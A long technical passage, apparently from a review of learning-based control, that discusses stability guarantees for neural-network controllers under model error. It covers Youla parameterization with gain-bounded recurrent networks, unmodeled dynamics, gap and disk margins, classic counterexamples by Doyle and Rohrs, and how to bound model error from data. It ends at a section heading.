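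The condition can be checked exactly when Q multiplies the innovation by a constant q. The loop's pole is then 0.5 + 0.3q, which is 0.8 for q = 1, 1 for q = 1.67 and 1.1 for q = 2, so the loop is unstable from q = 1.67 upward. As in the earlier small-gain example, the condition is exact only for positive q, because the loop is stable for negative q down to −5.

The Youla construction still allows a much higher network gain than direct feedback. The real plant's gain is 1.3 / 0.5 = 2.6, so the small-gain theorem would limit a network acting directly on the measurement to a gain of 0.38. The limit for Q is more than four times as high because the model error has a much smaller gain than the plant.

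Other errors in the equations have the same effect. If the real plant retains 60 percent of its output at each step and the model retains 50 percent, a constant command of 1 brings the plant to 2.5 and the copy to 2. The gain of Δ is then 0.5 and the limit on Q is 2. But an error that does not depend on the commands does not create a loop. If the plant matches the model but starts at 4 while the copy starts at zero, the innovations are 4, 2, 1 and so on, whatever Q does. Galimberti and colleagues prove that any stable Q is safe if the difference between plant and model dies out under every command. A wrong initial state in a stable linear plant is an error of this kind.

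### When the size of the error is unknown

Applying the condition requires a value for γ_Δ. Galimberti and colleagues say this value would probably be unknown in practice, and suggest lowering γ_Q until the loop is stable. The theorem guarantees that this eventually works if γ_Δ is finite. In the extreme case of Q = 0, the controller does nothing, and the plant is stable by assumption.

But a test can fail to reveal that the loop is still unstable. With q = 1.7, just above the limit, the pole is 1.01 and a deviation takes about 70 steps to double, so a 50-step test on a noisy machine could easily miss the growth. A nonlinear Q may also respond weakly to the test signals and strongly to others. An engineer who lowers γ_Q until the instability disappears has evidence about the runs that took place, but no proof for the real plant. A proof requires an upper bound on γ_Δ, which has to come from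 data or from known limits on the plant's parameters.

The network's gain must also be guaranteed to stay below the limit set by the stability condition. Wang and Manchester used four kinds of recurrent network as Q on a simulated cart-pole whose pole could weigh from 0.2 to 2 kg. Only the REN had a prescribed gain bound. Training an ordinary recurrent network of ReLU neurons, whose outputs have no upper limit, produced an unstable policy. The two networks with bounded internal states gave stable responses, but nothing ensured that their gains stayed below the limit.

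The REN also performed best. Its cost was within 0.55 percent of the optimum for a known pole mass, compared with 7.7 percent for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used type of recurrent network. When the carts started outside the training range, the LSTM's gap rose to 16 percent, while the REN remained close to the optimum. In this experiment, the gain limit did not reduce performance.

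### How an unknown disturbance can destroy contraction

If the plant is nonlinear, Q's output can affect its input even with an exact model. Barbara and colleagues demonstrate this with a plant that has one state. With its reference signal set to zero, the plant is

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t)

where w is an unknown disturbance. The observer is an exact copy without the disturbance, x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + u(t). The plant and the observer are both contracting, because the function 0.5|x| at least halves the distance between any two points. No base controller is needed. Q has no memory. Its output is 2.5 − 5e if that is negative, and zero otherwise, so it has a Lipschitz bound of 5. All four assumptions hold.

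With a constant disturbance of 2, the plant settles at about −1.44 if it starts at 0 and the observer starts at −1. If the plant starts at −1 and the observer at 0, the plant eventually cycles forever through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. The loop is therefore not contracting, even though each of its components is contracting.

The reason is in the equation for the innovation:

e(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t) + e(t)| − 0.5|x̂(t)| + w(t)

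The terms with x̂ would cancel if the plant were linear. Because they remain here and x̂ depends on the commands, Q influences its own input. Without a disturbance, the innovations decay to zero and the two runs converge.

But the influence is limited, because the two absolute values can differ by at most |e|. The size of each new innovation is therefore at most 2 plus half the size of the previous one, so whatever Q does, the innovations eventually stay below any level greater than 4 in magnitude. At e = 4, Q's command is −17.5, and with commands no larger than that in magnitude, the plant eventually stays within about 2 × (17.5 + 2) = 39 of zero.

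Barbara and colleagues prove that a property of this kind, which they call d-tube contraction, holds under their four assumptions and a mild extra condition on how the components respond to their inputs. The d stands for the unknown disturbances. Two runs with the same inputs approach each other until the distance between them is at most a constant times the largest disturbance. The loop still responds smoothly to known inputs such as a reference signal, because the observer receives them too. This property is stronger than a finite gain and weaker than contraction. A machine that settles in a steady wind during one test may therefore settle at a different place in the next test in the same wind, or not settle at all.

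In this example, a different observer would have avoided the problem. The plant's state is measured without noise, so the prediction could start from the latest measurement instead of the previous prediction: x̂(t+1) = 0.5|y(t)| + u(t). The innovation then equals the last disturbance, Q does not affect it, and the loop is contracting. Barbara and colleagues prove that this works for every nonlinear plant with a perfectly measured state, given a suitable base controller. If some states are hidden, the observer must use its own estimates, and the problem can return.

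The bounded tube does not make the construction safe against model error. If the 30 percent error in the earlier example is treated as a disturbance, w = 0.3u, that disturbance grows with Q's commands, and the tube grows in proportion to it. Without a limit on Q's gain, nothing bounds the disturbance or the tube.

### Different limits for slow and fast signals

A single gain limit can be needlessly strict, because the model error may be large for slow signals and small for fast ones. In the linear example, a constant command of 1 leads to an innovation of 0.6. If the command instead alternates between 1 and −1 at every step, the innovation alternates with a size of only 0.3 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.2. Q could therefore have a gain of up to 5 on fast signals.

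A filter in front of the network makes use of this difference. Let the network receive

ē(t) = e(t) − 0.5e(t−1)

instead of e. Apart from disturbances, ē(t) is equal to 0.3u(t−1), so the path from commands to the network's input now has a gain of 0.3 at every frequency. The small-gain condition allows the network a Lipschitz bound of anything below 3.33. The filter halves constant signals and multiplies alternating ones by 1.5. Filter and network together can then have a gain of up to 1.67 on constant signals and up to 5 on alternating ones, which are the two limits for the constant q.

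Barbara and colleagues prove the general version. They place fixed, stable linear filters before and after the trainable network and measure the incremental gain from the network's output back to its input through the filters, the plant, the base controller and the observer. If the product of this gain and the network's Lipschitz bound is below one, the loop is contracting and has a finite incremental gain. The condition covers uncertain parameters, and in the nonlinear case it restores contraction that a disturbance could otherwise destroy. It can also use other incremental IQCs instead of gains. Known inputs are outside the feedback loop, so the gain from them needs no tight limit. Wang and Manchester point out that Q's gain from a reference signal may be arbitrarily large, as long as it is finite.

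Limiting Q's gain narrows the choice of controllers. The theorem that the Youla construction includes every stabilizing controller assumes an unrestricted Q. Bounding Q excludes some controllers that would have been stable on the real plant, but makes it possible to prove that all the remaining ones are stable.

### The cart-pole with an uncertain mass

Barbara and colleagues tried the frequency-weighted method on a simulated linear cart-pole with a 1 kg cart and a pole 10 metres long. The controller did not receive the pole's mass, which could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. The base controller was linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG), a design that combines an observer with linear feedback and is optimal for a linear plant with known parameters and Gaussian noise. They designed it for a mass of 0.2 kg and adjusted its observer so that the loop would be stable over the whole range. They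 then trained a REN as Q, using batches of 64 random masses.

The comparison controllers were LSTMs that acted directly on the measurements and added their output to the same base controller, an arrangement known as residual reinforcement learning. Here it came without a stability guarantee, and the LSTMs often became unstable during training, which caused spikes in their cost. The trained LSTM performed well over most of the mass range. With the lightest pole, its motion stayed close to that of the guaranteed Youla controller for the length of a training run and then diverged. The Youla controller was stable at all tested masses in runs eight times as long as those in training. Its cost was very close to that of a time-invariant LQG controller given the true mass.

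The two controllers in this comparison differ in network type, in the signal the network receives and in whether the network's gain is bounded. Barbara and colleagues therefore trained three more versions, all with gain bounds chosen to keep the loop stable. The table's limits for signals of different speeds combine the network's gain bound with the gain of its filter, which is calculated from the filter's continuous-time formula.

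| Version | Lipschitz bound of the network | Limit for very slow signals | Limit at 10 cycles per second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youla, nonlinear, with filter | 1.7 | 0.04 | about 1,300 | close to optimal |
| Youla, linear, with filter | 1.7 | 0.04 | about 1,300 | levelled off at a much higher cost |
| Youla, nonlinear, no filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | higher cost |
| Residual, nonlinear, with filter | 0.15 | 0.0002 | about 6 | extreme loss of performance |

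The bounds in the second column are not comparable with one another, because each applies to a differently filtered signal. The first network's bound of 1.7 does not make it more cautious than the network with a bound of 120. Its filter allows it to react about ten times as strongly to fast signals, which a controller needs to do to catch a falling pole, and far less strongly to slow ones. The residual version also receives the measurement instead of the innovation. Extra commands affect the measurement much more, so the small-gain condition forces a much lower limit on that network.

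The experiment therefore supports the Youla construction as well as the gain bound. A bound on the residual network made the loop stable but left the network too weak to help much. The linear Q had the same bound and filter as the best version but performed much worse, so the network's nonlinearity also mattered. Barbara and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear Q learned to adapt to different pole masses.

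### Where the limit for the mass range came from

The guarantee for the cart-pole depends on a valid bound on the model error for all masses from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. Barbara and colleagues plotted how strongly the base-controlled loop responds at each frequency for several masses and chose a filter whose inverse lies roughly above these curves. They call this "a good heuristic" for an upper bound. They then set the network's Lipschitz bound to the inverse of the filtered loop's largest gain over all frequencies. They do not say which masses they used to calculate that gain, or prove that no mass in between gives a larger one.

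The small-gain theorem is valid, but its premise has been shown only for the cases that calculation covered. If the calculation used a finite set of masses, the result is proven for those masses and is a plausible assumption for the others. With one parameter and smooth curves, the assumption is probably correct, and the simulations agree with it. With ten uncertain parameters, a grid of ten values for each would have ten billion points, and checking only a few combinations would provide much weaker evidence.

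Some bounds do cover a whole range of plants. Wang and Manchester computed their base controller from LMIs that had to hold for every pole mass from 0.2 to 2 kg. The mass enters these inequalities linearly, so if they hold at both ends of the range with the same values of the unknowns, they hold everywhere in between. This proves a limit on the gain of the base-controlled loop, which would allow a network acting directly on the measurements a gain of up to about 6. For Q, Wang and Manchester estimated a limit of 60.

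The limit of 60 on the gain of Q depends on knowing that the real and modeled loops respond in nearly the same way. The LMIs bound the gain of each loop at about 1/6 but do not compare the loops, so the difference between them could have a gain of up to 1/3. That would limit the gain of Q to 3, half of what direct feedback would allow. The advantage of the Youla construction comes entirely from the separate estimate of the model error. If that estimate is too low by a factor of two, the true limit is 30, and a network built to a bound of 60 no longer has a stability guarantee.

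## Unmodeled dynamics, delay and stability margins

Unmodeled dynamics are effects that the nominal model leaves out, such as a motor taking time to build up torque, a beam bending before it moves, or a measurement arriving late. An engineer can design for a range of pole masses because mass is a parameter in the model, but these effects have no such parameter. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, nominal models are commonly quite accurate for slow signals and less accurate for fast ones. Sometimes the required performance doesn't justify measuring the fast effects, and sometimes the designer understands them but leaves them out. They barely show when someone applies a command and watches the response, but in a feedback loop they can determine whether the machine is stable.

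### Alike in open loop, different in closed loop

Engineers usually write a linear plant in continuous time as a transfer function, in which s stands for taking the rate of change. For example, 100/(s+1) is short for

rate of change of y = −y + 100u

In open loop, meaning without feedback, a constant command of 1 takes this plant's output to 100 within a few seconds. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, compare it with

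100 / ((s+1)(0.025s+1)²)

Each factor 0.025s+1 adds a 25-millisecond lag, such as a motor or sensor filter might cause. Given the same command, the outputs of the two plants never differ by more than 4.5 as they approach 100.

Now close the loop with unit feedback, where the command is the reference minus the output. The first plant becomes

rate of change of y = −101y + 100 × reference

which is stable and settles with a time constant of about 10 milliseconds. For the second plant, stability depends on the roots of a cubic:

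0.000625s³ + 0.0506s² + 1.05s + 101 = 0

A loop whose characteristic polynomial is a cubic with positive coefficients is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here the products are 0.053 and 0.063, so the loop is unstable. It would be stable if the 100 in the plant were replaced by any positive number below 84.

The lags matter because the loop is so fast. The controller tries to correct an error within 10 milliseconds, but its command takes several times that long to affect the output. Meanwhile the controller keeps applying corrections, so the output overshoots by more each time.

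Unit feedback also fails the small-gain condition for Youla controllers. If 100/(s+1) is the model and the lagged plant is the real one, the model error has a gain of about 4.8, so the condition limits Q's gain to 0.21. Unit feedback is equivalent to a Q with a gain of 1. The error is small compared with the plant's gain of 100, but large enough to matter for a controller this aggressive.

Åström and Murray's other pair is 100/(s+1) and 100/(s−1). Five seconds after a command of 1 in open loop, the first plant's output is 99 and the second's is about 14,700 and still growing. With unit feedback, the time constants are 1/101 and 1/99 of a second, and the outputs settle at 0.99 and 1.01 for a reference of 1. A learned plant model can therefore have an open-loop prediction error of a few percent and be useless for a stability proof, or have an enormous error and be good enough.

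### The gap metric

The gap metric is large for the first pair of plants and small for the second, as a distance useful for control should be. It compares all the combinations of command and output that each plant allows, rather than the outputs for one command. It is the largest distance from a combination of size 1 on one plant to the nearest combination on the other.

Several researchers developed distances of this kind, and Vinnicombe's version is easy to calculate for plants with one input and one output. It uses the frequency response. If the command is a sine wave of ω radians per second, the output of a stable linear plant settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, but with a different size and a shift in time. Replacing s by jω in the transfer function, where j is the square root of −1, gives a complex number P that contains both changes. At each frequency, the distance between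 two plants is

|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) · √(1 + |P₂|²))

The overall distance is the largest value across all frequencies, provided the plants meet a condition on their unstable parts, which both pairs do.

For a constant command, ω is 0 and the second pair gives 100 and −100. Their distance is 200/10,001, or about 0.02, and it is smaller at other frequencies. The distance between the first two plants reaches 0.89 at about 65 radians per second. At that frequency the first plant amplifies by only about 1.5, and the lags strongly affect the size and timing of the output.

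The same formula measures how much change a loop can tolerate. With unit feedback, the loop can sustain an oscillation if P equals −1 at some frequency. The distance from 100/(s+1) to −1 is never less than 0.707, and unit feedback stabilizes every plant within that distance of 100/(s+1). This guarantee covers 100/(s−1), which is 0.02 away, but not the plant with the lags, which is 0.89 away. *Distance measures, RS conditions and RP guarantees* (Papageorgiou and Lanzon, 2006) generalizes the idea to many descriptions of uncertainty. When two plants have the same controller, a smaller distance between them guarantees a larger remaining stability margin and a tighter bound on the difference in performance.

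### Gain, phase and delay margins

A stability margin measures how much a loop can change in a particular way before it becomes unstable. Unlike the gap metric, it doesn't require a second plant for comparison. The gain margin is the factor by which the plant's response can grow before the loop becomes unstable. Some loops, including every loop that stabilizes an unstable plant, also have a lower gain margin, which limits how far the response can weaken before the loop diverges.

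The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a sine wave keeps its size after one trip around the loop. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop can tolerate at that frequency. Because the controller subtracts the measurement, a total lag of 180 degrees, or half a cycle, turns correction into reinforcement. The delay margin is the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate. If there is only one crossover frequency, the delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by that frequency in radians per second.

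Halving the gain of the lagged plant to 50 makes unit feedback stable, with a gain margin of 84/50, or 1.68. The crossover frequency is about 31 radians per second, where the phase margin is 16 degrees, or 0.28 radians, so an extra delay of 9 milliseconds would make the loop unstable. The loop fails both classical requirements listed in *Control System Synthesis* (Kergus and Åström, 2020), which are a gain margin above 5 decibels (a factor of 1.78) and a phase margin above 45 degrees.

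Delay can be worked out by hand for an integrator, a plant whose output changes at a rate equal to the command. With a controller of gain k and a delay of T seconds, the loop is

rate of change of y(t) = −k · y(t − T)

If k · T = π/2, the wave y = cos(kt) satisfies this equation, so the oscillation neither grows nor fades. The loop is stable if k · T is below π/2, the same limit as for the 1 kg cart with the late velocity reading. The delay limit is about 157 milliseconds for k = 10 per second and 31 milliseconds for k = 50 per second.

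The phase margin is 90 degrees for both values of k, so quoting a phase margin without the crossover frequency is not enough. A machine that needs 10 milliseconds to read its sensor, 8 to compute the network's output and 15 to transmit the command has a total delay of 33 milliseconds, not counting any delay from sampling. With this delay, the system remains stable at k = 10 but becomes unstable at k = 50.

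A network's slope changes with its input, so the loop has no single value of k, but a built-in Lipschitz bound can still limit the effect of delay. Suppose the command to the integrator is −φ(z), where z is the output from T seconds ago, φ(0) = 0 and the slopes of φ lie between 0 and L. The delay error, which is the difference between the present output and z, equals the plant's movement over the last T seconds, so its size as a signal is at most T times that of the plant's speed. Integrating the inequality z · φ(z) ≥ φ(z)²/L over time shows that the size of the speed is at most L times that of the delay error, plus a constant that depends on the starting conditions. Together, the two bounds give a loop gain of at most L · T, so by the small-gain theorem the commands decay to zero if L · T is below 1. With L = 50, every such network tolerates any delay below 20 milliseconds, compared with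 31 for the linear controller of gain 50.

### Disk margins

A real actuator can respond too strongly and too late at the same time. As Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, point out, a loop with large gain and phase margins can become unstable under an arbitrarily small change of both together. A disk margin covers the combination. Let f be the complex factor by which the plant's response changes. A loop has a symmetric disk margin of size r if it stays stable for every factor of the form

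f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), with |δ| below r

Here δ may be any complex number of that size and may vary with frequency. These factors fill a disk around f = 1. Setting δ to −r and r gives the smallest and largest gains, so the gain may lie anywhere between (2−r)/(2+r) and (2+r)/(2−r). A pure phase shift of θ corresponds to |δ| = 2 tan(θ/2), so the guaranteed phase margin is 2 arctan(r/2).

| Disk size r | Gain range | Phase margin |
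|---|---|---|
| 0.353 | 0.70 to 1.43 | 20° |
| 0.67 | 0.50 to 2.0 | 37° |
| 0.83 | 0.41 to 2.4 | 45° |

One can test a particular combination of gain change and phase shift by computing |δ| = 2 · |f − 1| / |f + 1|. With r = 0.67, the loop tolerates twice the gain with no phase shift, or 37 degrees of shift with no change in gain. At one and a half times the gain, it is guaranteed to tolerate slightly more than 30 degrees. The lagged plant with a gain of 50 has a disk margin of about 0.24, which guarantees that it tolerates a 28 percent increase in gain alone or a 14 degree shift alone. Both figures are smaller than the plant's separate gain and phase margins.

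Junnarkar and his co-authors extend the definition to nonlinear loops by letting δ be any system with a gain below r, including nonlinear and time-varying ones. Engineers can then specify a margin for a neural network in the terms that aviation regulators use for ordinary controllers.

However, a disk of fixed size does not contain a pure delay. A delay of T seconds shifts a signal at π/T radians per second by half a cycle, which makes f equal to −1 and δ infinite. Motor lag also falls outside every disk with r below 2, because f approaches zero as signals get faster. This is rarely a problem in a linear loop, because the analysis can treat each frequency separately and the loop usually responds weakly to fast signals. For a nonlinear network with only a disk certificate, even a delay of 1 millisecond needs a further argument, such as the IQCs for delay that Yin and colleagues use.

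### Stability without a margin

Stability on the nominal model does not guarantee any particular stability margin. Linear quadratic control, the version of linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control in which sensors measure every state exactly, guarantees a phase margin of 60 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels, or a factor of two. LQG has to estimate the states with an observer, and it was an open question whether it guarantees anything similar until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it guarantees no margins.

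His proof is an example with two states:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

The sensor measures x₁ with noise of intensity 1, and the disturbance w has intensity σ. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², accumulated over time. Suppose that the real plant responds m times as strongly to commands as the model. For the optimal controller, Doyle derives two conditions that stability requires, one of which is

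m < 1 + 1/(d · f), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Both d and f are always above 4, so a plant that responds 6.25 percent more strongly than the model destabilizes the loop for any choice of q and σ. Larger values of q and σ make the limit tighter. Doyle points out that engineers had often regarded large values as a way to make the loop less sensitive. He concludes that designers have to test the margins of each design, and suggests adding fictitious noise when designing the observer.

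Barbara and colleagues trained a Youla-REN on this plant, where their networks with direct feedback had become unstable. With ten random seeds, the cost settled smoothly near the optimum, and the trained controllers remained stable in runs longer than those in training. The Youla theorem predicts this result because the simulated plant was the nominal model.

Barbara and colleagues report costs for this experiment but no margins. Doyle's formula gives an idea of how small the margins could be. The experiment's cost weight corresponds to q = 1,000,000 in Doyle's notation.

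| Controller | Value of σ | Upper limit on the tolerable increase in plant response |
|---|---|---|
| Base controller | 10 | 0.017% |
| Optimum for the training problem | 1,000 | 0.003% |

The formula is for continuous time, but the simulation used steps of 10 milliseconds. A network can also come close to the optimal cost without having the optimal controller's margins, so the trained controller may be more robust than the table's second row suggests. But if the real plant responded only 0.02 percent more strongly than the model, the base loop would be unstable even without the network, and the Youla theorem would no longer apply. Repeating the simulations with short delays and with plants that respond slightly more strongly would have shown how much the trained network tolerates.

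### Rohrs's counterexample

Adaptive control researchers had a similar dispute in the 1980s. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs. Several schemes came with proofs that all signals stay bounded even if the designer does not know the plant's coefficients. The proofs assumed a limit on the plant's order, the number of states it has.

Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein tested such schemes on a plant that the designer models as 2/(s+1). The real plant also had a fast, well-damped part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). On the model, negative feedback with any gain k is stable. On the real plant, the stability polynomial is

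s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k

and the test for cubics gives a limit of k = 17. The adaptive controller needed a gain of only 1 to make the modeled plant behave as intended, so it seemed to have plenty of room.

In one simulation, the reference was constant and a small sine wave of 16.1 radians per second disturbed the measurement. The controller changed its feedback gain at a rate proportional to the tracking error times the measurement. Both signals contained the sine wave, and the square of a sine wave is positive on average, so the gain slowly rose until it passed the stability limit and the output diverged. In other simulations, a reference signal at that frequency, where the real plant's lag is 180 degrees, caused instability without any disturbance.

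Åström analyzed the examples in a 1983 reply. A constant reference gives the controller too little information to determine two gains, so the gains can drift. A reference at 16.1 radians per second makes the controller adapt at a frequency where its model is wrong. Adaptation can work despite the unmodeled dynamics if the references are slower and sufficiently varied and the filters are suitable. Other researchers changed the adaptation rules. Leakage steadily pulls the gains back toward chosen values, a dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small, and projection keeps the gains within fixed limits.

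The replies showed that adaptive control could be made robust, but the original proofs did not cover the real plant. The repairs also required new information, because a dead zone requires a bound on the disturbance and projection requires gain limits that suit the real plant. In the example, a projection limit of 5 would have kept the feedback gain well below 17, but a limit of 20 would not have prevented the failure. A network with fixed weights cannot drift in this way during operation, but training can still give it gains that are safe only on the model.

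### Training to a required margin

Designers can include a margin among the conditions that training has to satisfy. Junnarkar and colleagues do this for a recurrent network similar to a REN. They describe the change in the plant with one IQC and the neurons with another, and derive an LMI that proves the required disk margin. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to increase the reward.
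2. A solver tests whether the new weights satisfy the LMI. If they do, training continues from them.
3. If they do not, the solver finds a certified controller near the new one and keeps its certificate.
4. The algorithm then replaces the new weights by the closest ones that this certificate covers.

The third step would ordinarily be too hard, because the unknown weights are multiplied by unknown quantities in the proof. A change of variables removes most of these products and leaves a semidefinite program. This method checks or corrects the weights after every training step, so each accepted controller has its own certificate, whereas a REN is constructed so that every parameter value is safe.

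They tested the method in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible rod one metre long, with a 0.1 kg mass at the top. The network had two states and 16 neurons, and its only input was the position of the rod's tip. They required r = 0.353. Over three training runs, the unconstrained networks averaged a reward of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000. Requiring the margin reduced this by about a quarter, to 2,250, but the network still performed considerably better than a linear controller with the same margin, which averaged about 1,500.

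Training used the flexible rod, but the certificate applies to a simpler model with a rigid rod. The aim was to demonstrate design with a simple model, so it matters whether the flexing falls inside the certified disk. For very fast signals, it does not. With the masses used in the example, a sudden push on the cart initially accelerates the tip of the flexible rod in the opposite direction, at about 13 percent of the rigid model's rate. This corresponds to f = −0.13, while a disk of size 0.353 contains no negative factors. The loop with the flexible rod may well be stable, and the rewards from the two-second runs give some reason to think so, but the disk margin does not prove it. The certificate also leaves out the simulation's 20-newton force limit.

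Junnarkar and colleagues' 2026 adversarial-training method works directly with the nonlinear plant. It starts with a controller and storage function from an LMI. It then searches for the combinations of state, disturbance and model error that most violate the stability conditions, and trains the controller and storage function to remove these violations. When the search finds none for a set number of rounds, the method enlarges the region, using simulated trajectories that converge to the target. Finally, it uses α,β-CROWN to determine how much of the region can be certified.

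The method was tested on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 metres, whose motor can produce only 2 percent more torque than is needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. In the earlier comparison with the LMI test, which allowed torque errors of up to 25 percent, training the controller and the storage function together enlarged the certified area from 6.0 to 8.1. Training only the storage function gave 7.1, so about half of the improvement came from a better proof for an unchanged controller.

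The result covers every constant gain from 0.75 to 1.25, a smaller gain margin than the classical requirement of 5 decibels. It does not provide a phase or delay margin. The method assumes that the torque error at each instant is at most 25 percent of the command at that instant. Any delay, however short, violates this assumption, because when the command passes through zero, a late actuator is still applying the previous torque. Covering delay and motor lag requires constraints that extend over time, and Junnarkar and colleagues list the extension to integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) as future work.

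## Bounding the model error from data

A gain limit on Q, a disk margin and a range of torque errors each depend on a bound on how far the real plant may be from the model. Engineers can sometimes get this bound from physics, for example from the lightest and heaviest loads a robot can carry. For friction, flexing or the errors of a learned model, they usually need measurements. Measurements alone can show that the model error is at least a certain size, but an upper bound also requires an assumption about the plant that the measurements cannot prove.

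### Why a test gives a lower bound

In the earlier example, the model error turned commands u into innovations e by

e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + 0.3u(t)

Engineers write this system as Δ = 0.3/(z − 0.5), where z shifts a signal one step forward in time. Its gain γ_Δ is 0.6, so γ_Q has to stay below 1.67. An engineer who doesn't know the equation can switch Q off, send test commands, record the innovations and divide the size of the innovations by the size of the commands.

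| Test command | Measured ratio | Limit on γ_Q it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 in alternation, for a long time | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| a single pulse | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 1 for 20 steps, then zero | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 1 for 100 steps, then zero | 0.596 | 1.68 |

The alternating command is the fastest signal a sampled controller can send. An engineer who tested only with this command might accept a Q that multiplies the innovation by 3. The loop's pole would then be 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.4, so every deviation would grow by 40 percent per step.

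All four measurements are correct, but a finite number of tests cannot rule out another command that would give a larger ratio. Noise can also make a measured ratio too high, so it may not be a lower bound on the largest ratio.

A systematic search for the worst command can get closer. In *Sampling Strategies for Data-Driven Inference of Input-Output System Properties*, Koch, Montenbruck and Allgöwer (2019) describe experiments that approach the gain of a linear plant without a model, using each result to choose the next input. For a plant with one input and one output, the experimenter can reverse the recorded response in time, send it back in as a command, and reverse the new output to get a command that the plant amplifies more strongly. In the example, with only three commands and the three readings that follow them, one round starting from a pulse raises the ratio from 0.34 to 0.41.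 More rounds bring it close to 0.44, the largest value that any test of this length can show. The true gain of 0.6 appears only in much longer tests.

### Refuting a proposed bound

An engineer can also propose a bound and look for data that contradict it, which is known as model invalidation. The 20-step test refutes the proposal that γ_Δ is at most 0.3, but the alternating test is consistent with that bound even though it is false. When there is noise, the data refute a bound only if no combination of an error system within the bound and noise the engineer considers possible could have produced the recording. Allowing for more noise can therefore leave a false bound unrefuted.

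*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) applies this to systems known only from samples. It computes an upper and a lower function that must enclose the unknown system, then checks whether a new trajectory fits between them. A trajectory that doesn't fit cannot have come from the system, but one that fits might have come from a different system, so the paper says the test can only invalidate a model, not validate it. In the 1990s, Kosut used "unfalsification" for the corresponding approach to uncertainty models, and *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (2025) returns to it. An unfalsified bound is one that the data have not yet contradicted.

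Invalidation is much safer when the engineer starts with a wide set of models and uses data to remove some of them. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) does this for a system that controls the dose of an anesthetic. The safety system starts with a set of patient models and keeps the patient safe under all of them. During the operation, it drops the models that do not fit the patient's response, which allows less cautious dosing. If the data contain little information, or a sensor fails, it keeps every model and the dosing stays cautious. If the engineer instead starts with a small bound and enlarges it only when data refute it, missing data leave the bound too small.

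But the wide set also has to contain the real plant. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) proves that, for a class of uncertain linear plants, any finite range of parameters the designer allows for leaves out some values that make the loop unstable. Data collected later can shrink the set of models but cannot add a plant that the designer left out.

### Assumptions that turn data into an upper bound

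The single pulse in the table gave a ratio of only 0.35. If the engineer knows that the model error is linear and has one state, the same pulse reveals the gain exactly. An error system of that kind has the form

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + b · u(t)

The innovations after the pulse are b = 0.3 and a · b = 0.15, so a = 0.5 and the gain is b/(1 − a) = 0.6. Under the assumption about the plant class, these values of a and b also determine the response to all the commands that the engineer never sent.

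It can also give a wrong answer. Suppose the real error contains a second, very slow part, 0.001/(z − 0.999), which adds 0.001 to each of the two readings. The same calculation gives a gain of 0.604. The true gain is 1.6, because a constant command of 1 slowly drives the second part's output to 0.001/(1 − 0.999) = 1. The correct limit on γ_Q is therefore 0.625, but the two readings give the engineer no reason to suspect that the calculated gain is wrong.

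If the readings are noisy, the engineer also needs a bound on the noise. For example, if the error again has one state and the readings are 0.3 and 0.15, each off by no more than a known amount, then the largest gain consistent with the readings and the noise bound is a guaranteed upper bound on the true gain.

| Largest possible reading error | Upper bound on γ_Δ | Limit on γ_Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
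| 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | none | none |

In the last row, the true values could be 0.2 and 0.25, in which case the error would grow on its own. Repeating the test or using a larger pulse would help. *Verifying dissipativity properties from noise-corrupted input-state data* (2020) gives the general calculation for linear plants whose states can all be measured. In a simulation of two random six-state plants, the computed bound was never below the true gain, and it tended to tighten as the number of samples grew from 8 to 25. The calculation takes a noise bound as an input, and its result is not guaranteed if the real noise exceeds that bound.

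Some methods need only one recording. *On the one-shot data-driven verification of dissipativity of LTI systems* (2021) estimated the gains of 200 simulated stable linear systems, each from 500 samples with a random input, and the estimates were close to the theoretical values. The random input matters because it contains both slow and fast signals. The method checks the gain over windows of a fixed length, which can be lower than the gain over unlimited time, as the three-step example showed.

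For nonlinear plants, engineers often assume a limit on how fast the model error can change from one state to another. If the one-step prediction error is 0.01 at every sampled state and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, then it is at most 0.05 anywhere within 0.02 of a sample. As with the gain, samples give only a lower bound on the steepest slope, because the error may change faster between them. The upper limit therefore has to come from physics or from another assumption.

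Data that are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, give a probabilistic bound. Independent draws from the same conditions are one example. Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 situations this way and records the largest prediction error. The probability that one more draw will exceed it is at most 1 in 1,001, because each of the 1,001 draws is equally likely to have the largest error. This requires no linearity, noise bound or slope limit. However, a controller that runs 100 times per second takes 360,000 steps in an hour, so about 360 steps per hour could exceed the recorded maximum, and the bound does not limit by how much. Consecutive states of a machine also depend on each other, so they are usually not exchangeable.

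In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) illustrate how a probabilistic model's error estimate can mislead when the designer's assumptions are wrong. They fitted two kinds of model to noisy measurements of a wavy terrain, with no measurements from a stretch in the middle. A model built from periodic functions that matched the terrain predicted the missing stretch well and gave a reliable error estimate. Models with unsuitable functions or settings, fitted to the same data, predicted the wrong shape and gave error bands that were too narrow.

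### Stability certificates computed from data

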